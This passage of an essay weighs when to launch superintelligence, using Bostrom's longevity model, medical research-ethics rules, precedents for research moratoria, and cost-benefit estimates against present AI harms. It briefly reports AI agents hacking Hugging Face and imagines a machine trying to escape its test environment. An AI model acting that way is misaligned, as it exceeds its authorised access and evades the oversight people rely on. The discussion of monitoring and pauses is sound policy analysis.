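For the test case, the simplest measure is expected years of life, without discounting or changes in quality of life. Launching now gives the average person 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years. If the launch is delayed ten years and 2.5% of people die each year, people live for an average of 8.8 of those ten years and about 78% survive to the launch. Waiting therefore gives the average person 8.8 + 0.78 × 0.99 × 1,400, or about 1,088 years.

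However, this greatly exaggerates the deaths during the wait. A death rate of 2.5% a year would kill nearly 1.8 billion of today's 8 billion people in ten years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million would die. The model is wrong because it gives a child and a 90-year-old the same chance of dying each year. Most deaths come late in life, so people can have 40 years left on average even though fewer than 1% die each year. The table shows how much this matters.

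| Life expectancy after success | Deaths during the wait | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 1.8 billion | 1,330 years | 1,088 years |
| 1,400 years | 620 million | 1,330 years | 1,288 years |
| 60 years | 1.8 billion | 57 years | 55.1 years |
| 40 years, as now | 1.8 billion | 38 years | 39.7 years |

With a realistic death rate, the advantage of launching now shrinks from 242 years to 42. It would disappear if the risk of launching now were about 8% rather than 5%, compared with about 22% under the higher death rate. If success does not lengthen lives, as in the last row, waiting is better.

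We could also launch after a shorter wait than ten years. The risk would fall from 5% to 1% in ten years if it fell by about 15% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date at that pace is now if 2.5% of people die each year, but a little over a year from now at the actual death rate. That wait adds only about one year to the average life, so the two dates are almost equally good.

In the small-probability variant, launching superintelligence now is far better than waiting if success gives people 1,400 years of life. If success doesn't extend life, waiting is better, but only by about 21 minutes per person.

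### Future people and past generations

The most obvious objection is that the calculation ignores everyone who might live later. On the total view, their interests could easily outweigh those of the living. Bostrom told readers who raised this that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out.

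In a comment on Bostrom's paper, one reader tested how the results change if people care a little about later generations, enough to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%, and people still expect to live about 1,008 more years instead of 1,120. The recommendation to hurry therefore holds only for people who care almost exclusively about those already alive.

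Another reader points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. It would have offered each person 70 expected years, more than most people then had left. If the alchemist had released it, probably nobody now alive would have been born. Someone who counts only existing people can reply that this would have been no loss to us, but most people will find that hard to accept.

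### Averages and unequal shares

An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, more than the present 40. By the simple formula, the launch would therefore be an improvement, even though it would kill 7.76 billion people. The formula allows this reading, since Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected fraction of people who die.

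He replies that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that the survivors and victims would have extremely unequal lives. These are good replies, but they all rely on considerations outside the calculation. Anyone who uses the model to defend a launch needs to explain why the same considerations don't count against a gamble with everyone's life.

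Unequal access to the cures raises a similar problem. If only 1% of people received them, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and a risk of up to 25% would be acceptable under the formula. Everyone else would face that risk and gain nothing. The average also doesn't reflect differences in age, and an 80-year-old has much more reason than a 20-year-old to want an early launch.

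### Consent and people's own preferences

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill everyone who had refused the risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent. He thinks a launch should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Doctors sometimes treat unconscious patients without consent, but most people are able to say whether they consent to a launch.

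Bostrom partly answered a similar comment. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the costs and benefits to inform it, and that the same is true for AI, whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open whether anyone may act on it before people have agreed.

Häggström also objects that the model replaces what people want with what would give them long and pleasant lives. Many people also care about their descendants or the survival of humanity. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents want safety for their grandchildren while younger people want early cures for their grandparents. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström suspects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept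 for the chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question absurd rather than name even 1%. That is a guess, and patients often accept similar risks for much smaller benefits. But if he is right, calculating an acceptable risk on their behalf would be paternalistic.

His harshest criticism is that the paper's stated limits work as a "deniability clause". If anyone attacks its conclusions as reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one perspective. But philosophers regularly explore views they don't hold, and Bostrom states the limits in the title and again near the start. The criticism is stronger against Bostrom's conclusion, where he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count.

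### Whether the cure would come

The models assume that every successful launch leads to the cures. Bostrom admits that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but a million years would give nearly the same answer about when to launch, because the main concern is already to reach the new era alive. The answer depends much more on whether success would greatly increase life expectancy at all. If the test case uses realistic death rates, life expectancy after a launch would have to be at least about 260 years for launching now to beat waiting ten years.

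Ordinary medicine or weaker AI systems might also slow ageing without a superintelligence, and fewer people would then die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. In the pause scenario above, if the death rate fell to the same low level before the launch, the best pause for an 80% risk would grow from 6.3 to 18 years. One reader complains that he never estimates how likely such progress is. This omission matters because the surgery analogy is much weaker if a safer drug may soon be available. Bostrom replies that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI might speed it up.

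### What the model can answer

The model is sound for the narrow question of which launch date would give people now alive the longest or best lives on average, if everyone shared in the cures. It shows that a person who cares only about their own survival could reasonably accept a risk of 5% or more, and that some people would die because of a delay. It can't show that a company is entitled to impose the risk, or that the same date would be best if future people also counted.

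When the only question is how long people live on average, comparing superintelligence to a risky medical treatment gives a useful standard for judging a proposed pause. If 170,000 people die each day and success would give each survivor 1,400 years of life, a one-year delay lengthens the average life only if it lowers a 5% extinction risk to about 4.3% or less.

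## Borrowing the rules of medical research

A patient considering an established heart operation can ask how many earlier patients survived it. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so a launch is more like an experiment in which everyone alive is a subject. Medicine has strict rules for experiments, partly because researchers have abused their subjects. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. *The Belmont Report*, which the US health department (HHS) published in 1979, discusses this case and sets out ethical principles for research.

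### The four principles

In the same year, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which proposes four principles for medicine as a whole. Autonomy means respecting people's informed decisions. Non-maleficence means not harming people, and beneficence means doing them good. Justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly. The Belmont Report has three principles because it includes "do not harm" under beneficence. It derives a practical requirement from each: informed consent from respect for persons, an assessment of risks and benefits from beneficence, and fair selection of subjects from justice.

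In the test case, the principles conflict. Autonomy and non-maleficence count against exposing people to a 5% risk of death without their agreement, while beneficence might favour launching now for the cures. Whether the launch is just depends on who would receive those cures. The Belmont Report objects to research that burdens groups unlikely to benefit, so a launch that endangered everyone and cured only the rich would be unjust. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles, so people have to weigh them in each case. In research, a committee does this before the study starts.

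### Reviewing the risks and benefits

Federally funded research in the United States must follow the Common Rule (eCFR). The rule would not cover a company that launched a product with its own money. Most people would also be bystanders rather than subjects, since the company would not be studying them. But *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that review boards identify and reduce serious risks to bystanders, such as the partner of someone in a vaccine trial. A board could review the company's launch for similar risks.

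An institutional review board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal.

The board must find that the study exposes nobody to unnecessary risk. Launching now fails this requirement, because the decision-maker could launch in ten years at a fifth of the risk. Launching later might also fail, if more testing could easily reduce the remaining 1%. Ordinary deaths during the wait don't count at this stage, because they are not risks of the research. Those deaths matter when the board asks whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits.

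The answer depends on the subject. A 5% risk may be reasonable for an 80-year-old who will probably die during the wait, but not for a healthy 20-year-old. Drug researchers can avoid this problem by choosing who takes part, and they often test highly toxic cancer drugs only on patients whom other drugs have failed. A launch would expose everyone to the risk, including about 2 billion children. When a study exposes children to more than minimal risk for their own benefit, US rules require the balance of benefit and risk to be at least as good for them as the alternatives. For a healthy ten-year-old, waiting is better in the test case, but not in the small-probability variant if the cures would be immediate.

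A board would give no weight to people who might never be born, so its assessment would leave out the further loss from extinction. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, and it tells boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying what a study teaches. This omission doesn't support the equivalence view, because the rules weren't written with experiments that could end humanity in mind.

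### Equipoise

Researchers who assign patients to treatments at random must not knowingly give some of them the worse one. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that random assignment is acceptable when experts genuinely disagree about which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. An individual doctor may have a strong opinion, as long as the profession is divided. The trial should also be able to settle the disagreement.

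There is no equipoise about the extinction risk in the test case, because the probabilities are known. People disagree about the launch date because they disagree about how much future people matter, and a trial can't settle that disagreement.

Experts do disagree about the facts of real superintelligence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

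But a launch would do little to settle this disagreement. Suppose the board thinks a 5% risk and a 1% risk are equally likely. After a successful launch, the probability that the risk was 5% would fall only from 50% to 49%. A failed launch would be stronger evidence, but nobody would survive to use it. If half of the experts thought a new drug was safe and the other half thought it might kill every patient, a sensible board would ask for more laboratory work rather than approve the trial.

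### Consent

The Belmont Report divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Subjects must know the risks and alternatives, understand what they have been told, and be free to refuse or to withdraw at any time. Some people might understand the launch of a superintelligent AI well enough to agree to it, but those who refused could not stay out of it, and nobody could withdraw once it had begun. A launch would therefore fail this standard whether it happened now or in ten years, though weaker kinds of public consent might justify the risk.

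US boards can waive consent for some studies, but generally only if the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. A 5% chance of death is far too high. The variant, in which the launch carries a one-in-a-million risk, is harder to rule out. People already face an average risk of 21 in a million of dying from ordinary causes each day, so a board that considered each person separately might call the launch's risk minimal and waive consent. This would be a mistake, because the rule doesn't account for everyone dying together.

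### Monitoring and stopping

Large drug trials often have an independent committee that reviews the results during the trial. In 1989, researchers stopped giving patients two drugs for irregular heartbeats after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. A review board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. In the test case, neither safeguard would work after launch because the machine would kill everyone within days, so the stopping rules would have to apply to the tests before launch. For example, the board could cancel the launch if the machine tried to escape from its test environment.

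AI companies have sometimes stopped work after something went wrong. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Medical practice supports his view, because a committee that sets its stopping rules in advance is less likely to explain away a bad result once money and reputations depend on continuing.

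The monitors also need independence and power. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflict of interest. In the test case, the decision-maker reviews their own launch, which no medical board would accept. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors with bank regulators, arguing that bank oversight works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's latest proposals partly answer this objection because they would let the government block dangerous training and releases.

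### Emergency research without consent

The closest legal precedent for experimenting on people who have not agreed is a US rule from 1996. It covers studies such as a comparison of two treatments for cardiac arrest, where patients are unconscious and may have only minutes to live. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls the rule a "narrow exception" to consent. The table takes the rule's main conditions from eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* and applies them to launching now in the test case.

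| Condition | Does the launch meet it? |
|---|---|
| The subjects' lives are in danger | Yes for the dying, but not for most people |
| Existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Yes for ageing and many diseases |
| The subjects' condition prevents them from consenting, and there is no time to ask a representative | No, since most adults can answer and there are ten years to ask them |
| Nobody can identify the likely subjects in advance | No, since everyone is a subject |
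| Animal and other earlier studies suggest a direct benefit to the subjects | Doubtful, since weaker AI systems are the only evidence |
| The risks are reasonable given the subjects' condition | For some older and sicker people |
| The study would be impracticable without the exception | Yes, since 8 billion people will never all agree |
| Researchers consult the affected communities and publish the risks beforehand | Only if the decision-maker arranges it |
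| An independent committee monitors the study | Only before the launch |

The launch clearly fails the conditions about consent. The exception applies only to patients who can't be asked, so it doesn't cover people who might refuse. Consultation doesn't replace consent either, because the rule requires consultation as an extra protection. The health department's version of the rule is nearly identical, but UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that it excludes pregnant women and prisoners. That version could therefore never cover an experiment on everyone.

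A launch would come closer to meeting the conditions if an engineered virus were about to kill everyone and only a superintelligence might stop it. All lives would be in danger, existing treatments would be useless, and there might be too little time for a vote. Ordinary ageing is deadly too, but it leaves plenty of time to ask people what they want.

The exception also shows that halting research can do harm. According to *Research Without Consent* (2003), the exception ended a moratorium that had nearly shut down resuscitation research for almost four years. Patients whose hearts stopped during those years could not benefit from treatments that researchers might otherwise have tested.

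### Precedents for stopping research

Scientists and governments have also halted or tried to halt other dangerous research. The table compares three examples with the Statement on Superintelligence and Anthropic's recent delay.

| Research | Who stopped it or called for a halt | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Combining DNA from different organisms, 1974–75 | Leading scientists in the field | Agreed safety measures |
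| Making pathogens more dangerous, from 2014 | The US government, by withholding money | A new system of review |
| Editing genes that children inherit, from 2015 | Scientists and professional societies | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Researchers, public figures and other signatories | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | The company itself | Better security and alignment |

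In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The halt worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and those that could had little money at stake. AI companies are competing for enormous profits, and nobody knows how to weaken a superintelligence so that it could not survive an escape.

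Governments have more power to enforce a halt. In 2014 the United States paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The current US approach dates from a May 2025 executive order, which told agencies to end funding for dangerous experiments in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy replaced the 2024 rules. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties work against universities, which depend on federal grants, but would affect AI companies that raise their own money much less.

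Heritable genome editing shows how much damage one defector can do. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to proceed without evidence of safety and broad societal consensus. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. The next year, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium, initially for perhaps five years, and in 2025 three professional organisations proposed one lasting ten years. A moratorium on superintelligence would need much stronger enforcement, because a single forbidden launch could kill everyone, whereas the gene-editing experiment put a few children at risk.

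The Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025, has conditions much like those of the 2015 summit. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, put the number of signatures at more than 130,000 by February 2026, up from 71,390 in an earlier count. The statement is too short to specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or what level of risk would be safe. In the test case, scientists could all agree that the risk after ten years was 1% and still disagree about whether that was low enough.

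*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governments could enforce such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that large training runs require. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. If only people alive today count and a successful launch would end ordinary deaths at once, a 20-year halt would have to lower the extinction risk by more than 15.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is impossible in the test case, where the total risk is 5%, but Scher and colleagues believe the real risk is much higher.

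Anthropic's delay is far more modest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. In medical terms, a sponsor postponed its own trial because it wanted higher safety standards, without an outside board requiring the delay. The sponsor also had money at stake, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

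The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research on more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to predict that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

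A short delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. About 510,000 people die every three days. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a three-day delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the extinction risk by more than about one in 16,000. Better security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, though nobody has measured whether they will.

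### Where the analogy fails

Doctors had widely prescribed the drugs in the 1989 trial because they made heartbeats more regular. Only the comparison with the placebo group showed that the drugs were killing patients. The launch of a superintelligence would have no control group, because there is only one Earth. Researchers also cannot start with a few dozen volunteers and enrol more people only if the first group stays healthy. They can compare weaker AI systems with one another in closed tests, but these tests may not reveal what a superintelligence would do once it was free to act.

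Compensation also fails, because extinction would leave no one to receive it. SACHRP notes that the US government gave reparations to infected partners and children of the Tuskegee subjects. Extinction would leave no courts, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a reckless launch as it might deter a reckless drug trial.

Another problem is that refusing one company's launch might let a less careful rival go first. When a board refuses a drug trial, its patients don't usually face a more dangerous version of the same trial elsewhere. Suppose a company's launch would carry a 5% extinction risk now or 1% in ten years, and a rival's launch would carry a 15% risk. Refusing the immediate launch then lowers the overall risk only if the chance that the rival goes first is below about 29%.

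*Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, describes the same pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But every developer can claim that its rivals are more dangerous, so a board would need evidence before approving a launch on those grounds. Drug regulators reduce the pressure by holding every company that sells in their country to the same rules. A national regulator could do this for AI companies at home, but it could not protect its citizens from a superintelligence launched abroad.

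## Setting priorities between extinction risk and present harms

Inspectors, review boards and years of safety testing cost money that could instead buy malaria nets or pay for checks on biased medical software. How much to spend on preventing extinction depends on what the money would achieve, as well as how likely and how bad extinction is. Some bioethicists think the risk already gets too much attention.

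### The complaint from bioethics

In *AI and the falling sky* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that headlines about extinction divert attention from the harm AI is already doing. They accept that people should take the risk of extinction seriously, but want them to consider it alongside other problems.

Critics of the focus on extinction risk first object that many of the warnings come from the heads of AI companies, who profit from AI and so have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics. *A Sleight of Hand* (Tumilty, 2024) adds that talk of extinction makes the companies' products seem more powerful than they are. But a company that sells AI also has a reason to play down the danger, so we can't tell from the conflict of interest which way its statements are biased. The conflict also doesn't explain warnings from people like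 Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic.

Jecker and colleagues also think that the people most worried about extinction are too similar to speak for humanity. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. A magazine article they cite describes the movement's typical member as a university-educated white man in his twenties who lives in North America or Europe. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that more than a third of the principles came from the United States and Britain, and none from Africa or South America.

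The present harms they list are biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of artists and writers, misinformation, and loss of privacy. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on the patient's race or gender. AI systems can also disadvantage people who are missing from the data. An average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique generates none, so systems trained on such data may not account for Mozambicans' needs.

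Another complaint is that discussions of extinction from AI usually leave out nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. Jecker and colleagues assume that these are at least as likely as AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about them. They give no estimates to support the assumption, and the inconsistency could equally be a reason to do more about nuclear weapons. The best-known warning, a 2023 statement that they quote, puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

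Jecker and colleagues also want ethicists to give AI's benefits as much weight as its risks. Their examples are a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help. These benefits came from specialised systems, which a ban on superintelligence could still allow. They reply that it may be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous.

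They suggest solidarity and the African ethic of ubuntu, which starts from people's relationships with one another, as alternatives to utilitarian impartiality. In their reading, ubuntu permits some partiality towards people alive now, much as someone may put family first. They also cite a view they find in African philosophy that past, present and future generations form one community. They argue that solidarity among the living would build the trust needed to deal with any global threat.

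This approach is attractive, but it doesn't clearly make extinction less important. Launching a superintelligent AI with a 5% risk of causing extinction would endanger everyone's living relatives, and if extinction followed, the community of generations would end. Jecker and colleagues point out that people who never exist are not wronged, but this doesn't apply to the 8 billion living people the AI would kill.

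### Charismatic threats and the pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, suggest how fear of AI might crowd out other concerns. People care more about the Siberian tiger than about the equally endangered sandy blind mole-rat, because tigers are charismatic. Agar and Vilaça think threats can be charismatic too. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

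They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, worrying more about rogue AI means worrying less about something else, and they fear that this will be climate change because it is dull by comparison.

Some writers distinguish two kinds of cause that might make people worry more about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence, such as a scientific report that the climate is warming faster than expected. An extrinsic cause, such as an exciting film, changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence. By this standard, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an intrinsic cause, since it gave evidence of how real systems behave.

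Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they don't estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. Without such an estimate, they can show that films increase fear of AI but not that people fear it too much. Extrinsic causes of fear, such as films, can even bring concern closer to the right level. Agar and Vilaça grant that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously, may have done this for climate change.

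Agar and Vilaça propose "imagination insurance" as a remedy. Before an insurer sets a price for travel insurance, it has to list what could go wrong, including boring mishaps such as lost luggage. Agar and Vilaça want people from many cultures to do the same for human extinction, so that nobody overlooks a threat just because it hasn't appeared in a Hollywood film. This would cost little, but a longer list of threats isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget between them.

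### Whether warnings distract people

The argument that extinction risk gets too much attention combines two claims. The first, which is empirical, is that warnings about extinction make people neglect present harms. The second, which is about justice, is that a narrow group sets priorities at the expense of people whom AI already harms. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

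*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the empirical claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment doesn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias.

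The best test so far comes from the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The February experiment had 3,000 participants from the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800 from the United States. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

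Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

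| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

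The last three rows don't show the clear falls expected if the headlines had distracted people. The only fall was in the perceived impact of immediate harm in May. It narrowly missed significance after correction and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. In June, all groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry, because people could rate every danger highly without choosing between them. The ratings in the table also covered only AI, whereas Agar and Vilaça are mainly concerned about climate change.

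The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money, so either might neglect present harms even if the public did not. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

The evidence about policy is less systematic. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at new policies, internet searches and funding for groups that work on present harms. It finds some evidence, none of it conclusive, that attention to extinction had not reduced any of these. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that he was wrong about the distraction argument.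 He thinks campaigners on extinction and on present harms have benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

Nobody seems to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but a later study casts doubt on how compelling people find extinction risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They therefore have an interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. Their data predate the public debate that followed Coxon's resignation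 in September 2026.

### What remains of the claim about justice

The experiments don't affect the claim about justice. If a few companies and donors decide which dangers matter, people in Mozambique have a legitimate complaint even if nobody is distracted from present harms. *Democratising Risk* similarly argues that the usual approach to studying existential risk doesn't represent most people's values and is aligned with elites who are adding to the danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries rank extinction first, and points to the misinformation that Kenya has already suffered.

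These are strong reasons to give more people a say in setting priorities, but weaker reasons to spend less on preventing extinction, because a more representative group might not choose to spend less. A farmer in Kenya would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and has had less say than a Californian engineer in whether to take the risk.

Tumilty objects that longtermists can make uncertain benefits to future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now. This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but the case for spending money on extinction risk doesn't have to rely on benefits to future people. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on longtermism because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, but they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent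 catastrophes.

### Putting a price on the risk

In cost-benefit analysis, economists compare money with deaths by looking at how people trade money against small risks to themselves. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for $1,000 more pay. On average, one of them will die from the extra risk, and together they will receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, though it doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that sum. US government agencies use about this figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

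The same method applies to extinction risk. If a programme lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, each American's chance of dying falls by one in 1,000, which is worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans. If the programme costs $34 billion, its benefits are 100 times its cost, even without counting foreigners or future generations.

The programme might still not be the best use of the money. It would save an expected 340,000 American lives at $100,000 each, whereas a donor might save a life by spending roughly $5,000 on mosquito nets. If we count everyone in the world, the programme would save an expected 8 million lives at $4,250 each, about the same as with nets. But if it reduced the risk by only a hundredth as much, it would barely be worthwhile for Americans, and nets would save far more lives for the same money.

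The economist Charles Jones applies this approach to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his baseline case, he assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years and gives no weight to future people. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

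If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3% of GDP. If the calculation includes as many future people as are alive today, the figure rises to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

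These numbers seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. With GDP of about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In return, their risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare the benefit with only one year's cost, although the spending lasts ten years. If it included all ten years of cost, the first dollar in the baseline case would buy less than 50 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget would be zero.

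By the corrected calculation, the United States should still spend about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5%, as in the test case. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years is also worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 1,100. It is uncertain whether the spending would achieve this, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research reduces the risk.

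*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches an even larger figure. They find that even at AI experts' lowest estimates of the danger, it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. But they assume this spending would eliminate the risk, which nobody knows how to do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm humans, without asking what incentives it would have to help them.

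Valuing lives by what people would pay for safety also favours the rich, a problem Jecker and colleagues would recognise. Poor people can't pay as much, so the method values a Malawian's life far below an American's unless the analyst deliberately uses the same figure for both.

In the small-probability variant, removing the one-in-a-million risk is worth $10 to each American, or $3.4 billion in total. That might justify some careful testing, but not a budget of $310 billion a year.

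In the main test case, money could be most useful for shortening the wait. If faster research lowered the risk to 1% in two years instead of ten, and the cures then worked immediately, it would prevent nearly 500 million ordinary deaths. Even if this cost $2 trillion, it would be about $4,000 per life saved.

### What health workers owe

Ord proposes spending 1% of world output on preventing existential catastrophes of all kinds. Kellis and Torres calculate that this came to $1 trillion in 2023, more than enough to end world hunger and extreme hardship and to supply clean water in 140 poorer countries. But they don't think the world has to choose between these causes, because money for both could come from the 2.3% of world output that countries spend on their armed forces and the 9.1% they spend on travel.

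How health workers should weigh extinction risk against present harms depends partly on their view of extinction. On an equivalence view, they have no special duty to prevent it, only their usual duty to prevent suffering and death, so medicine could stay much as it is. A strong longtermist might conclude that a large part of the health workforce should leave patient care to work on humanity's long-term survival, but this would be hard to defend even on longtermist grounds, because few nurses could do much about superintelligence and their patients would suffer immediately.

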